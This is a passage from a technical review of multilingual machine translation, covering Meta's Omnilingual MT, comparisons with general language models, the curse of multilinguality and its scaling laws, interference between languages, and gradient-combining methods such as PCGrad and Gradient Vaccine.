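The partly shared model beat the fully shared one both times, but Liao and colleagues changed the sharing and the training task together, so either could be responsible. Nearly all of its lead over bridging through English came from translation between French and Spanish, where it scored more than three points higher in both directions. On the four directions that involve German, it led by less than 0.4 points. French and Spanish share features that English lacks, such as grammatical gender and formal and informal words for "you", and bridging may well lose this information. Bridging still did better for Arabic, Russian and Chinese, which are much less similar to one another.

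### Sixteen hundred languages

The discussion so far assumes that the model has learned both languages well and lacks only examples of translation between them. But most of the world's 7,000 languages have hardly any text to learn from.

The largest attempt to deal with this is Meta's *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026), a family of translation models for more than 1,600 languages, eight times as many as the company's No Language Left Behind project covered. Most of these languages have very little data. Of the 1,561 language varieties in Omnilingual MT's Bible test, 1,289 have between 1,000 and 40,000 translated sentences, roughly a Bible's worth or less.

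The Bible also makes up a large part of the training data. It exists in over 2,000 languages, and its chapter and verse numbers align the translations automatically. Its language is old-fashioned and its subject matter is narrow, so the team added dictionaries, web pages and PDF files, newly commissioned translations, and about 135 million synthetic sentence pairs.

The models start from Llama 3, Meta's general-purpose language model, whose vocabulary broke text in rare languages into tiny fragments. The team doubled the vocabulary to 256,000 tokens, which cut the average sentence from 80.7 tokens to 44.8 across 212 language varieties. In a controlled test on a one-billion-parameter model, this change alone raised chrF++, the score based on overlapping characters, from 17.8 to 22.5 for translation out of English and from 35.9 to 38.7 for translation into English.

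They then trained two designs. One, OMT-LLaMA, keeps Llama's structure and comes in sizes of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. They continued Llama's training for up to 50,000 steps on single-language documents, each preceded by the language's name, and on sentences paired with their translations. Next they fine-tuned the models on instructions, and then used reinforcement learning to reward translations that scored well on automatic measures.

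OMT-NLLB has 3 billion parameters and a separate encoder and decoder, and it translates from 1,600 languages into 250. Its encoder already gave sentences with the same meaning nearly the same vector, whatever their language, a property that *The Missing Ingredient* needed an extra loss term to create. The decoder can therefore learn from text that has no translation, by reconstructing each sentence from its vector. Of the 114 languages with substantial amounts of such text, 105 improved, and the average gain when translating from English was 5.2 chrF++ points. Later training stages gave the decoder access to every token of the source sentence and finally trained all the weights together.

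### Reading rare languages and writing them

Alastruey and colleagues counted how many languages their models can translate into English adequately. Using human ratings from 1 to 5 for a limited set of languages, they fitted a curve that predicts the human rating from an automatic score. They then applied the curve to translations of the Gospel of John, which they had kept out of their own training data. The threshold was a predicted rating of 2.5, which roughly means that the translation conveys the core meaning more often than not. OMT-LLaMA passed it for 440 languages, OMT-NLLB for 416, and the 3-billion-parameter model from No Language Left Behind for 221.

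The number of passably understood languages doubled, but the number understood well, at a predicted rating of 3.5, was about 130 for all three models. These figures are hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that the models are close to solving the understanding half of the problem, since over 1,100 of the 1,560 languages tested fall short of even the lower threshold.

The Gospel is also a rather easy test. About 30% of its verses closely resemble verses in other books, and Llama 3 was very likely trained on the Gospel in English. A model that recognizes a verse might recall part of the English instead of translating it.

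Writing in a rare language is harder than understanding one. When the team translated the Gospel from English, the output of every existing model they tried fell to near-random quality after its best 300 to 400 languages. The Omnilingual models stayed above that level for about 1,200. But output that is better than random can still be poor, and none of the automatic measures can show whether a sentence in a rare language is grammatical. All the models also sometimes wrote in the wrong language, as earlier models had, so the team used a language detector to mark such output down.

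For languages with between 40,000 and a million translated sentences, the Omnilingual training improved the original 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 more at writing than at reading. On BOUQuET, a new test of everyday and formal text in 275 languages, its score for translating into English rose 41%, from 27.5 to 38.7 chrF++. Its score for translating out of English more than doubled, from 13.1 to 30.8.

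Speakers of the languages broadly agreed when they rated translations by OMT-LLaMA and the best competing model in 57 directions. From languages with plenty of data into languages with little, OMT-LLaMA's average rating was 2.99, compared with 1.61 for the competing model. In the opposite direction, the averages were 3.26 and 2.69. Raters still gave mostly the lowest rating in some directions, such as Spanish to Tzotzil (a Mayan language of Mexico).

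### Small translation models against a large general one

The paper's boldest finding is that its models with 1 to 8 billion parameters match or beat Llama 3 with 70 billion. On average they do, but the breakdown by amount of data is more interesting. (The "all" rows also count languages with 1 to 50 million sentence pairs.)

| Translated sentences per language | Llama 3 70B | OMT-LLaMA 8B | OMT-LLaMA 1B |
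|---|---|---|---|
| **Into English (chrF++)** | | | |
| Over 50 million | 65.0 | 65.1 | 63.0 |
| 40,000 to 1 million | 33.3 | 38.7 | 34.7 |
| 1,000 to 40,000 | 26.2 | 27.6 | 24.1 |
| Under 1,000 | 24.0 | 21.6 | 19.9 |
| All | 37.6 | 40.6 | 37.9 |
| **Out of English (chrF++)** | | | |
| Over 50 million | 60.2 | 60.7 | 56.5 |
| 40,000 to 1 million | 23.7 | 30.8 | 25.1 |
| 1,000 to 40,000 | 16.2 | 18.8 | 14.9 |
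| Under 1,000 | 14.3 | 12.6 | 12.3 |
| All | 28.2 | 32.8 | 29.1 |

The smallest model wins narrowly because it does better on languages with a moderate amount of data, though it loses on those with the most and the least. Even the 8-billion-parameter model loses to Llama 70B on languages with fewer than 1,000 translated sentences, the closest thing here to unseen languages. The Omnilingual training gave no advantage over a large general model on these languages, and helped most on those with some data to learn from.

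OMT-LLaMA specializes in translation but shares one set of weights among 1,600 languages, so its success is not a case for training one model per language. A further experiment gives more direct evidence on whether that breadth helps. The team adapted the original 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 to just 25 languages, 20 of them among the hardest, by fine-tuning it on 11,000 to 300,000 translated examples per language and letting it look up similar sentences with their translations before answering. On the 20 hardest languages, it reached 27.9 chrF++ into English and 20.1 out of it. A version of OMT-LLaMA without this extra fine-tuning or lookup scored 29.9 and 24.1.

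Both models had trained on those translated examples, so breadth may explain the difference, but so may the broad model's much longer training, better vocabulary, and exposure to other kinds of text in the same languages. When OMT-LLaMA could also look up sentences, its score for translation into English rose to 36.2, a large gain without any change to its weights.

### Do general models now lead?

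The general models that *Omnilingual MT* used for comparison were already old by late 2026. In *Hy-MT3* (2026), the Tencent Hunyuan Team compares its translation models with much newer general models. The team's largest model has 30 billion parameters, uses 3 billion of them per token, and covers 102 languages, up from its predecessor's 38.

The table gives scores from 0 to 100 on two tests. One tests translation between English and 64 lower-resource languages, in both directions. The other uses material from WMT26, the 2026 edition of the main yearly machine translation contest. TransRubric and GEMBA are methods that use language models to grade translations. "Thinking" means the model writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers.

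| System | 64 languages, TransRubric | 64 languages, GEMBA | WMT26, TransRubric | WMT26, GEMBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hy-MT3 30B (translation) | 92.74 | 87.15 | 85.63 | 81.07 |
| Tower-Plus 72B (translation) | 55.82 | 53.04 | 65.57 | 64.06 |
| Qwen3.8-Max (general) | 92.99 | 88.89 | 86.88 | 81.28 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol (general, thinking) | 93.84 | 88.08 | 89.49 | 81.73 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (general, thinking) | 95.13 | 90.83 | 89.19 | 81.27 |
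| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (general, thinking) | 96.61 | 89.37 | 92.57 | 83.46 |

General models translate better than specialised translation models, at least with thinking enabled. The size of the lead depends on the grader. On the WMT26 material, DeepSeek leads Hy-MT3 by seven points on TransRubric but by little more than two on GEMBA, and one of TransRubric's two graders is DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. With thinking disabled, Hy-MT3 is roughly level with Qwen3.8-Max and uses less than a thirtieth of the computing. A translation model can therefore still be the sensible choice for translating millions of sentences, though Tower-Plus shows that specialising in translation doesn't guarantee good results.

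On difficult Chinese and English texts that require background knowledge, Hy-MT3 scored 88.93, while Qwen3.8-Max scored 92.30 even with thinking switched off. The Hunyuan team attributes the gap to the larger model's capacity to store facts about the world.

Comparing Hy-MT3 with its predecessor shows how much it matters whether a model has trained on a language. The predecessor didn't cover the same 64 languages, and it scored 67.75 on them on TransRubric. Hy-MT3 also scored three to four points higher than its predecessor on 33 widely used languages, so the wider coverage did no visible harm there. The team had changed other things too, so this gain is weak evidence that adding languages improved translation of those already covered.

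Some WMT26 entrants relied entirely on general models. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) prompted language models to produce a series of candidate translations through repeated refinement, then had other models compare the candidates in pairs and vote. They entered all 23 translation directions this way. In tests on the previous year's material, voting on pairs clearly beat scoring each candidate alone.

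These results don't overturn what Alastruey and colleagues found about writing rare languages. The newest general models do well on 64 lower-resource languages, but those have far more data than most of the 1,600. *WMT26 General MT shared task* (Kocmi, 2026) lists Ladin, Ligurian and Northern Sámi among its new target languages. These would have been a good test of the newest models, but they are the three languages that the Hunyuan team left out of its WMT26 scores.

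## When does adding languages hurt, and does a larger model cure it?

Translation models covering a hundred languages tended to gain quality in languages with little data and lose it in those with a lot. The loss is an instance of the curse of multilinguality, in which a model of fixed size eventually gets worse in each language as it trains on more of them. Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) named the problem in *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*, while building XLM-R, a Facebook model for text in 100 languages. Much of the later work, like theirs, concerns language models, which learn from ordinary text and need no translations.

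XLM-R is trained to predict tokens that have been hidden in a passage. Conneau and colleagues compared versions trained on different numbers of languages using XNLI, a 15-language test of whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Going from 7 languages to 15 improved accuracy, especially for low-resource languages such as Swahili and Urdu. Beyond 15, accuracy fell for all the languages they tracked. Overall accuracy was 71.8% with 7 languages and 67.7% with 100.

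Conneau and colleagues blamed limited capacity, and tested this by widening the network as they added languages. Each token's vector grew from 768 numbers with 7 languages to 960 with 30 and 1,152 with 100. The 30-language model matched the 7-language one, but the 100-language model still did worse. Its vocabulary may have been the bottleneck, because every model had the same 150,000 entries to share among its languages. In a separate test with 100 languages, they enlarged the vocabulary from 32,000 to 256,000 entries and narrowed the network to keep the number of parameters constant. Accuracy rose by 2.8%.

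So extra parameters can offset the harm from extra languages. The extra languages may still hurt, though, because a wide network with only 7 languages might have done even better. The final XLM-R result doesn't settle this either. With 550 million parameters and far more training text, the model scored 80.9%, about 10 points above an earlier 100-language model.

### The cost in small models

In *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?*, Chang, Arnett and colleagues (2023) expressed the harm from adding languages as an amount of text. They trained 1,989 single-language models for 252 languages, on 1 million to 1 billion tokens each, and fitted curves linking the amount of text to the model's performance. Then they trained 8,454 models on a target language plus ten others, keeping all of the target language's text and adding the other languages on top. They used the curves to estimate how much text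 a single-language model would need to do equally well.

For languages with only 1 million tokens, adding 100 million tokens in ten similar languages helped as much as having 33% more text of their own. Adding ten dissimilar languages helped as much as having 22% more. For languages with 1 billion tokens, adding another billion in other languages hurt as much as removing 63% of their own text, or 88% in the smallest models.

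The 63% makes the loss of quality look larger than it is. The curves flatten as text accumulates, particularly for small models, so a slight loss of quality corresponds to a lot of text. The 33% is also small in absolute terms, at about 330,000 tokens, and Chang and colleagues say that finding more text may be more practical.

"When Is Multilinguality a Curse?" concludes that training on very many languages may not be the best choice for any of them. Its networks had at most 45 million parameters, about a twelfth of XLM-R's size, which is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion. In its results, the larger networks gained more from added languages on languages with little data, and lost less on those with plenty.

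### Parameters and data per language

Shaham and colleagues studied this trend in translation, using larger models. They trained transformers of four sizes to translate from English into Spanish and several other languages. Spanish's 15.2 million sentence pairs made up 20% of the training data. With 11 or 44 million parameters, the shared model was much worse at Spanish than a specialist of the same size. With 176 million, the interference was gone, and with 704 million, the shared model was clearly better than the specialist.

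The 176-million-parameter threshold depends on the amount of data. When Shaham and colleagues cut Spanish to a quarter of its data (3.8 million sentence pairs) and the other languages in proportion, a model with about a quarter of the parameters (44 million) behaved much as the 176-million-parameter model had on the full data. This may explain why Arivazhagan and colleagues saw losses on their biggest languages with 400 million parameters, since the largest of those languages had over a hundred times as many sentence pairs as Spanish had in Shaham's full dataset.

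Adding more data in other languages made Spanish worse in the two smaller models, but adding a lot of it improved Spanish in the larger ones. Translation into English was less affected, as in earlier experiments, and got worse only in the smallest model.

Shaham and colleagues then held the amount of other data fixed and varied which languages it came from. They combined Spanish with an equal amount of French, Czech, Russian or Chinese, and found almost no difference between the four. Splitting the same 15.2 million other pairs among one, four or fourteen languages also made little difference. The similarity and number of the other languages had visible effects only when they cut Spanish to 118,000 pairs. French then helped a large model more than Chinese did, and several other languages were somewhat better than one.

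Fernandes, Ghorbani and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, studied the opposite extreme, in which data are practically unlimited. They trained over 200 models with 20 million to 1 billion parameters, each on two language pairs with at least 600 million sentences per pair, and varied the share $p$ of training that each pair received. The loss on language pair $i$ followed

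$$L_i(N;p)=\beta_{p,i}\,N^{-\alpha_i}+L_\infty^{(i)}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $L_\infty^{(i)}$ is the loss that would remain however large the model became. The share $p$ changed only the multiplier $\beta$. The exponent $\alpha$, which sets how fast the loss falls as the model grows, stayed the same.

This makes it possible to calculate an effective size, meaning the size of the specialist that would do equally well:

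$$N_{\text{eff}}=\left(\frac{\beta_{1,i}}{\beta_{p,i}}\right)^{1/\alpha_i}N$$

For translation out of English, the effective size was about $pN$. A billion-parameter model that spends half its training on German translates into German about as well as a 500-million-parameter model trained only on German. It made no difference whether the other half was French or Chinese. For translation into English, the effective size was larger than $pN$, so training on one language improved translation from the other.

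The ratio $N_{\text{eff}}/N$ doesn't depend on $N$, so a larger model doesn't cure this handicap. A shared model ten times the size still performs like a specialist half its size. The difference in loss does shrink, because both models approach the same floor. If $\alpha$ were 0.3, the shared model's loss above the floor would be $2^{0.3}$, or about 1.23, times the specialist's at every size, so the gap between them would shrink in proportion to the specialist's loss above the floor.

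This seems to conflict with the gain that Shaham and colleagues found at 704 million parameters, but the amount of data probably explains the difference. A large specialist trained on 15 million sentence pairs has more parameters than it needs and would benefit from more text, which the other languages partly supply. With 600 million pairs, it has too few parameters, and other languages only take up some of them.

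### A formula for the number of languages

Longpre and colleagues put both shortages into one formula. Their study, ATLAS, comprises 774 training runs of language models with 10 million to 8 billion parameters. To measure the effect of adding languages, they trained models on mixtures of 4 to 50 languages, giving every language in a mixture an equal share, and fitted the loss in a target language as

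$$L=L_\infty+A\,K^{\phi}N^{-\alpha}+B\,K^{\psi}D^{-\beta}$$

$K$ is the number of languages, $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens in the target language. The middle term is the loss from having too few parameters, and the last is the loss from having too little text. With $K=1$, the formula reduces to a standard one for single-language models.

The fitted exponents were $\phi=0.11$ and $\psi=-0.04$. The positive $\phi$ means that adding languages makes the shortage of parameters worse, while the negative $\psi$ means that it makes the shortage of text slightly less serious, because some of what the model learns from one language carries over to another. If the number of languages quadruples while the model's size and the text per language stay the same, the middle term is multiplied by $4^{0.11}$, an increase of about 16%, and the last term by $4^{-0.04}$, a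 decrease of about 5%.

A larger model, more data or both can keep the loss from rising as the number of languages grows. If that number grows by a factor of $r$, the combination that takes the least computing multiplies the parameters by $r^{\phi/\alpha}$ and the total tokens by $r^{1+\psi/\beta}$. For four times as many languages, that is 1.4 times the parameters and 2.74 times the total tokens, so each language gets 32% less text than before.

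For example, take a model with 2 billion parameters that covers 10 languages with 20 billion tokens each. To cover 40 languages equally well, it would need 2.8 billion parameters and 548 billion tokens, or 13.7 billion per language. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so it would increase by a factor of about 3.8 (1.4 × 2.74).

Training four separate 10-language models would take four times as much compute as training one, so sharing saves only about 4% of the compute. It saves more on the text needed per language and on the number of parameters to store, which is 2.8 billion instead of 8 billion. The calculation assumes that the text exists. In the dataset that Longpre and colleagues used, Swahili has 770 million tokens, so reaching 13.7 billion would mean training on all of it about 18 times, and the formula doesn't account for repetition.

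The formula gives a milder handicap than the one Fernandes and colleagues found. A 50-language model needs about 2.6 times as many parameters as a single-language model to keep the middle term the same, far fewer than 50 times as many. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because Fernandes and colleagues' effective size reflects everything that changes when a language gets a smaller share of training, while Longpre and colleagues count the reduction in text separately.

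### What each study held fixed

Longpre and colleagues report that the number of languages affects the loss far more than model size or the amount of data does, while Shaham and colleagues found that the number of languages hardly matters. Both can be right, because they kept different things constant.

Shaham and colleagues kept Spanish at half of the training data as they increased the number of other languages from one to fourteen. The number of Spanish sentence pairs and the combined total for the other languages both stayed the same. In ATLAS, each of the $K$ languages has a $1/K$ share of the data, so adding languages always reduces the target language's share, which Shaham and colleagues had found to be one of the factors that matter most. The ATLAS experiments never vary the number of languages while holding that share fixed.

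The effect looks even larger in Longpre and colleagues' plots, which compare each shared model with a single-language model trained on the same total number of tokens. With a total of 25 billion tokens and 50 languages, the shared model reads half a billion tokens of the target language and the single-language model reads 25 billion, so most people would expect the shared model to do worse. The worked case above implies that $\beta$ is about 0.15, so if the number of languages quadruples and the total stays fixed, the last term of the formula grows by about 16% instead of shrinking by 5%.

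The formula is also consistent with the gain at 704 million parameters. As a model grows, the middle term shrinks toward zero, leaving the last term. Adding languages reduces that last term, as long as no language's own text is cut to make room. A large enough model should therefore do better when trained on more languages.

Bafna, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure*, tested how much such choices matter. They trained small four-layer models on up to 100 languages in eight set-ups that combined three choices: whether total training stayed fixed or grew with the number of languages, whether the languages had equal or realistic shares, and whether the test covered all the languages or the same ten throughout. They checked how well the models' sentence vectors captured meaning within each language and matched translations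 across languages.

Four of the eight set-ups got worse on every measure as languages were added. The other four held steady or improved on at least one measure. These were generally the set-ups where the tested languages kept plenty of training text.

The same paper proves that there is, in principle, enough room for many languages, provided a good vector already exists for every meaning. Adding a few numbers to that vector can identify the language while keeping translations close together. The number of distinct labels that fit grows exponentially with the number of added dimensions, so the dimensions needed grow only with the logarithm of the number of languages. About 30 are enough for 7,000 languages, and even Conneau and colleagues' narrowest model has 768.

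So a shortage of vector dimensions probably doesn't cause the curse. But the proof assumes that all languages express the same set of meanings, and it counts only dimensions. A network could still have too few weights to turn each language's words into the right vectors.

### Adding languages without taking text away

Adding languages can hurt a small model even when each language gets as much training as before. In *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models*, Kesen, Kunz and colleagues (2026) trained models with 86 million parameters on 4, 8 and 16 languages, enlarging the training batches so that every language got the same amount of training each time. The models read text as images, so they have no vocabulary to divide among languages. Performance on the original four languages still fell on all five benchmarks between 4 languages and 16, which is good evidence that languages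 compete for capacity in a small model.

A 16-language model with 307 million parameters beat the smaller 4-language model on all five benchmarks. Kesen and colleagues trained no 4-language model of the larger size, so this comparison, like the one with the wider versions of XLM-R, can't show that the interference had gone. Neither a larger model nor more languages reliably helped with writing systems that were absent from training. Learning several scripts did help with unseen ones, compared with training on English alone, but four languages were about as good as sixteen.

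*The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization* (2026) reports a similar pattern on a narrower task, turning informal spellings into standard ones. When each added language came with its own data, performance with twelve languages was about 40% below its peak. When total tokens were capped, the drop was about 52%. Having less data per language therefore made the decline worse but did not cause all of it.

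Foroutan and colleagues tested many more languages and saw much less harm. They trained 3-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens, always including 40 billion tokens of English, and raised the number of languages from 25 to 400. When the other languages appeared in their natural proportions, the loss on English was 2.678 with both 25 and 400 languages. Loss on the other languages was also stable.

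This is weaker evidence than it seems for a test with 400 languages. The languages were added from largest to smallest, so in natural proportions the last few hundred contribute little text. A model trained on a small amount of Tongan learns little Tongan, and it would be surprising if its French got worse as a result.

A harder test used a sampling temperature of 3.3, which gives small languages a larger share of the training data. The loss on English rose from 2.675 to 2.707, and the loss on other groups of languages rose by up to about 0.1. The amount of English text stayed at 40 billion tokens, so a lack of it can't explain the rise in English loss. Foroutan and colleagues suggest that English benefits from text in related languages such as German and French, which this sampling reduces.

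For the other languages, part of the rise in loss did come from having less text. In further runs, Foroutan and colleagues added new languages while keeping the existing languages' data fixed at each step, and the loss rose less. They attribute the rest to noisy text in the smallest languages, which they call a "curse of data quality". This is plausible, since web text in rare languages is often poor, but they didn't test it by cleaning the text and training again.

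Other experiments introduced languages in stages, for instance English alone for the first quarter of training and the other languages afterwards. Each new stage temporarily raised the loss on languages the model had already trained on. By the end, the non-English languages had reached about the same loss regardless of the order. English did better when it came first, mainly because the model had trained on more English.

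### Which languages get in each other's way?

On Longpre and colleagues' transfer score, zero means that a model dividing its training equally between two languages needs 84 billion tokens to match a single-language model trained on 42 billion. The average score was −0.39 for pairs with different scripts, which corresponds to about 100 billion tokens, and −0.23 for pairs that share a script, or about 94 billion. So two languages typically interfere with each other a little, and less when they share a script.

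Some pairs do help each other, including Spanish and Portuguese, and Swedish and Norwegian. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages and French for 16. Scores also improved with model size, modestly for pairs that already helped each other and more for pairs that interfered, whose scores moved closer to zero. But Longpre and colleagues measured fewer than a hundred of their 1,444 scores directly and estimated the rest from the effects of fine-tuning a multilingual model on one language at a time, so scores for individual pairs of smaller languages should be treated with some caution.

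One language often helps another without being helped in return. Across all the pairs, the correlation between the effect of language A on B and that of B on A was −0.11, which is close to zero. French and Spanish affect each other about equally, as do Russian and Ukrainian, but Chinese and Farsi do not, nor do Russian and Vietnamese. Someone who wants to improve Farsi therefore can't choose which languages to train with it by looking at which ones Farsi improves.

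In *Interference Matrix*, Alastruey, Janeiro and colleagues (2025) found the same asymmetry. They trained a tiny two-layer model on every pair among 83 languages, with a million sentences per language, and compared each with a single-language model using the same relative measure as Shaham and colleagues. Welsh harmed its partners little but was harmed a good deal by them. The second language made performance worse in all but one of the results, in which Bosnian gained slightly from Croatian.

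Such uniformly bad results probably owe something to the design. The models were very small, and they all trained for 10,000 steps, so a model with two languages presumably read about half as much of each. But the ranking of partners carried over to 24-layer models trained on 20 million sentences per language. These are accuracies at identifying what a user wants from a short request:

| Language tested | Trained alone | With a partner expected to do little harm | With a partner expected to do more harm |
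|---|---|---|---|
| Greek | 45.78 | 42.69 | 40.20 |
| Burmese | 52.89 | 50.97 | 50.21 |
| Dutch | 44.56 | 43.50 | 41.55 |

(Each figure for a partner is an average over two languages.)

In the matrix, as in ATLAS, languages with the same script tended to interfere less with each other. Languages in the same family showed no such tendency in the matrix, though they did in ATLAS. A shared script can't be the whole explanation, because one of the two more harmful partners for Dutch was Xhosa, which also uses the Latin alphabet.

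Longpre and colleagues suggest that a shared script helps because the languages can share vocabulary pieces. Models that read text as images allow a partial check, since they have no vocabulary. In these models, adding four languages in the Latin script hurt the original languages about as much as adding four in new scripts, which is consistent with the suggestion. But Chang and colleagues found shared vocabulary mattered little once they accounted for similar grammar. For languages with 1 million tokens, grammatical similarity explained 24.2% of the variation in how well the models did, and adding shared vocabulary and geographical distance raised this only to 26.4%.

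The effect of language similarity seems to depend on how much text the target language has. Shaham and colleagues saw an effect with 118,000 sentence pairs and almost none with millions. Foroutan and colleagues trained models on a group of Slavic languages together with either English or Russian. English and Russian worked about equally well when the added language made up no more than half of the text. At higher shares, when little text was left for the smaller languages, Russian worked slightly better. A mixture of English and Russian worked best.

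The effect of script in ATLAS seems to be an exception, since the target language there has tens of billions of tokens. But the gap between 94 and 100 billion tokens is only about 7%, which would change the loss very little. Both Shaham et al. and Fernandes et al. could easily have missed an effect that small.

For languages with plenty of text, adding similar languages may even hurt slightly more than adding dissimilar ones. Chang and colleagues found this for languages with 100 million tokens or more, but they called the result surprising and had no explanation for it.

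### Starting from a multilingual model

Someone who needs a model for one language can also fine-tune a multilingual model on that language alone. Longpre and colleagues compared this with training a model from scratch. Their models had 2 billion parameters, and the multilingual one had been trained on 420 languages. The fine-tuned model was better at first, but the model trained from scratch overtook it after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language.

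The paper leaves the reason for a later study. The comparison also leaves out the compute used to train the multilingual model, which is reasonable if someone has already released one.

Few languages have enough text for the crossing point to matter. In the dataset, English has 2.8 trillion tokens, Russian 705 billion and French 363 billion, but Chinese has only 125 billion and Hindi 7.9 billion. A Swahili-only model would have to train on all 770 million Swahili tokens nearly 190 times to reach even the lower figure for the crossing point, so the multilingual model is a better starting point for Swahili.

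## Why do tasks help or hinder each other inside one network?

Researchers have proposed two ways tasks that share weights could help each other. A feature that develops for one task may be useful for another, as when learning to find the road's edges helped Caruana's network steer. A part of the network that several tasks use, such as a decoder that writes English, also gets more training examples than it would from one task. Tasks could hinder each other because the network has too few weights to learn them all well, or because training on one task moves the weights in a direction that worsens performance on another.

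The explanations for why tasks help each other are hard to separate, because more examples can themselves produce better features. But extra text for the decoder probably isn't the whole explanation, because adding it alone gave Firat and colleagues' German-to-English specialist less than a quarter of the gain from sharing.

The explanations for why tasks hinder each other are easier to tell apart because they imply different remedies. If tasks compete for weights, a larger network should help. If their updates conflict, combining the updates better should help even without enlarging the network.

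### A conflict between two tasks

A task's gradient gives, for each weight, how fast the task's loss rises as that weight increases. At each training step, the ordinary method for a shared network computes a gradient for each task, adds the gradients together, and moves the weights once, in the direction opposite to the sum.

Suppose a network has two weights, and the loss gradients are $g_1=(1,0)$ for the first task and $g_2=(-2,1)$ for the second. Decreasing the first weight lowers the first task's loss but raises the second's. The gradients sum to $(-1,1)$, so a gradient descent step increases the first weight, and the first task gets worse.

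Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, call two gradients conflicting when the cosine of the angle between them is negative. Here it is about −0.89. Their method, PCGrad, removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other:

$$g_1'=g_1-\frac{g_1\cdot g_2}{\lVert g_2\rVert^2}\,g_2=(1,0)+\tfrac{2}{5}(-2,1)=(0.2,\,0.4)$$

$$g_2'=g_2-\frac{g_2\cdot g_1}{\lVert g_1\rVert^2}\,g_1=(-2,1)+2\,(1,0)=(0,\,1)$$

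The new sum is $(0.2,\,1.4)$. For a small step, each task's loss changes by about minus the step size times the product of its own gradient with the combined one. In units of the step size, the changes are:

| Combined gradient | First task's loss | Second task's loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum, (−1, 1) | +1.0 | −3.0 | −2.0 |
| PCGrad, (0.2, 1.4) | −0.2 | −1.0 | −1.2 |

PCGrad helps both tasks, but it lowers the total loss less than the plain sum of their gradients does. This is true in general for very small steps, because following the plain sum lowers the total fastest. PCGrad can lower the total more only when the steps are larger.

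Yu and colleagues therefore argue that conflict between gradients does damage when one gradient is also much larger than the other and the loss curves sharply, so that the gradients change a lot within one step. The step then improves the dominant task less, and harms the other task more, than expected from the gradients at its start. They call these three conditions the "tragic triad" and prove that, when the conditions are severe enough and the step is large enough, PCGrad reaches a lower total loss than the plain sum of the gradients does.

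PCGrad's most striking results come from Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as pressing a button. With PCGrad, a shared network learned all the tasks in a set of ten and about 70% of those in a set of fifty. Without it, the network learned fewer than half in either set. Separate networks for each task eventually did as well as PCGrad, but needed about 2 million more samples of experience for the ten tasks and 15 million more for the fifty.

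### Gradients in translation

Wang, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Vaccine*, looked for such conflicts in translation. They trained models with 375 million parameters on 25 languages and regularly compared the languages' gradients on the same 3,000 sentences. Related languages had similar gradients, with the Slavic languages forming a cluster inside a larger European one. Gradients were also more similar for translation into English than out of it, which fits the greater gains other researchers had found for translation into English.

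They then trained models that each translated English into French and one other language. The more similar the two languages' gradients were, the better the French translations. Less conflict may not be the reason, because languages with similar gradients tend to be related and could help French by sharing useful features.

PCGrad rarely changed anything in these models, since most gradients already had a positive cosine. Wang and colleagues reasoned that French and Spanish gradients might still agree less than usual at a given step. Their method, Gradient Vaccine, keeps a running average of the cosine for each pair of languages in each layer. When the current value falls below the average, it adds some of one language's gradient to the other's to bring the cosine back up. These are the BLEU scores for translation out of English in a smaller test with four languages:

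| Training method | French | Czech | Hindi | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 41.80 | 24.76 | 5.77 | 9.77 |
| Shared, plain sum | 37.24 | 20.22 | 13.69 | 18.77 |
| Shared, PCGrad | 37.72 | 20.88 | 13.77 | 18.23 |
| Shared, Gradient Vaccine | 39.27 | 21.67 | 14.88 | 19.73 |

Gradient Vaccine improved all four languages, by 1.4 points on average, while PCGrad gained less than 0.2. Neither matched the specialist models on French and Czech. All the shared models used a sampling temperature of 5. Shaham and colleagues later found this too high for larger models, which often did better at 1 or 2, both on languages with a lot of training data and on those with little. The plain sum of gradients may therefore have done badly here because the data was poorly mixed.

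### The case for a plain weighted sum

In the two-weight example, PCGrad's combined gradient equals $3g_1+1.4g_2$, a weighted sum that counts the first task about 2.1 times as much as the second. Any ratio between 2 and 2.5 would have helped both tasks. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) proves that PCGrad always amounts to reweighting the tasks, with weights that can change at every step. Its value therefore depends on whether these changing weights do better than well-chosen fixed ones.

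Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues tested this on translation in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (2022). They trained models with 120 million parameters to translate English into French and Chinese, and varied French's share of the training examples from 10% to 90%. The resulting pairs of losses trace a trade-off curve, along which one language can improve only at the other's expense. PCGrad and four similar methods all produced models on this curve, so a fixed mix of data could match each of them. In most runs, the weights that these methods gave the tasks barely changed during training.

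The result was the same for French and German. For French and Romanian, a mix of about 30% Romanian and 70% French gave the best test results for both languages, although Romanian had only 610,000 sentence pairs. The special methods did worse because they weighted the two languages almost equally, which probably led the model to overfit the small Romanian dataset. *On the Pareto Front of Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2023) similarly reports that giving a low-resource language a larger share of training can lower its score.

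Computing a separate gradient for each task also cut training speed from about 12 steps per second to 5. Xin and colleagues found that a plain model four times as deep trained at about that slower speed and had lower losses on both languages. The larger network thus moved the trade-off curve, which five ways of combining gradients had failed to do. This suggests that interference here came from limited capacity rather than clashing updates, though deeper specialists would presumably have improved too. Xin and colleagues did not test Gradient Vaccine, so they could not tell whether a tuned mix would match its gains.

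Kurin and colleagues went further and weighted all tasks equally, minimizing the plain sum of the task losses. They added only standard techniques from single-task training, such as stopping early and randomly switching off parts of the network. On the fifty robot tasks, PCGrad scored slightly higher on average than the plain sum, but the difference was within the noise. Training took about 15 hours with the plain sum and more than a week with PCGrad. Kurin and colleagues suspect that the plain sum did badly in Yu and colleagues' experiments because the rewards for different tasks were on different scales.

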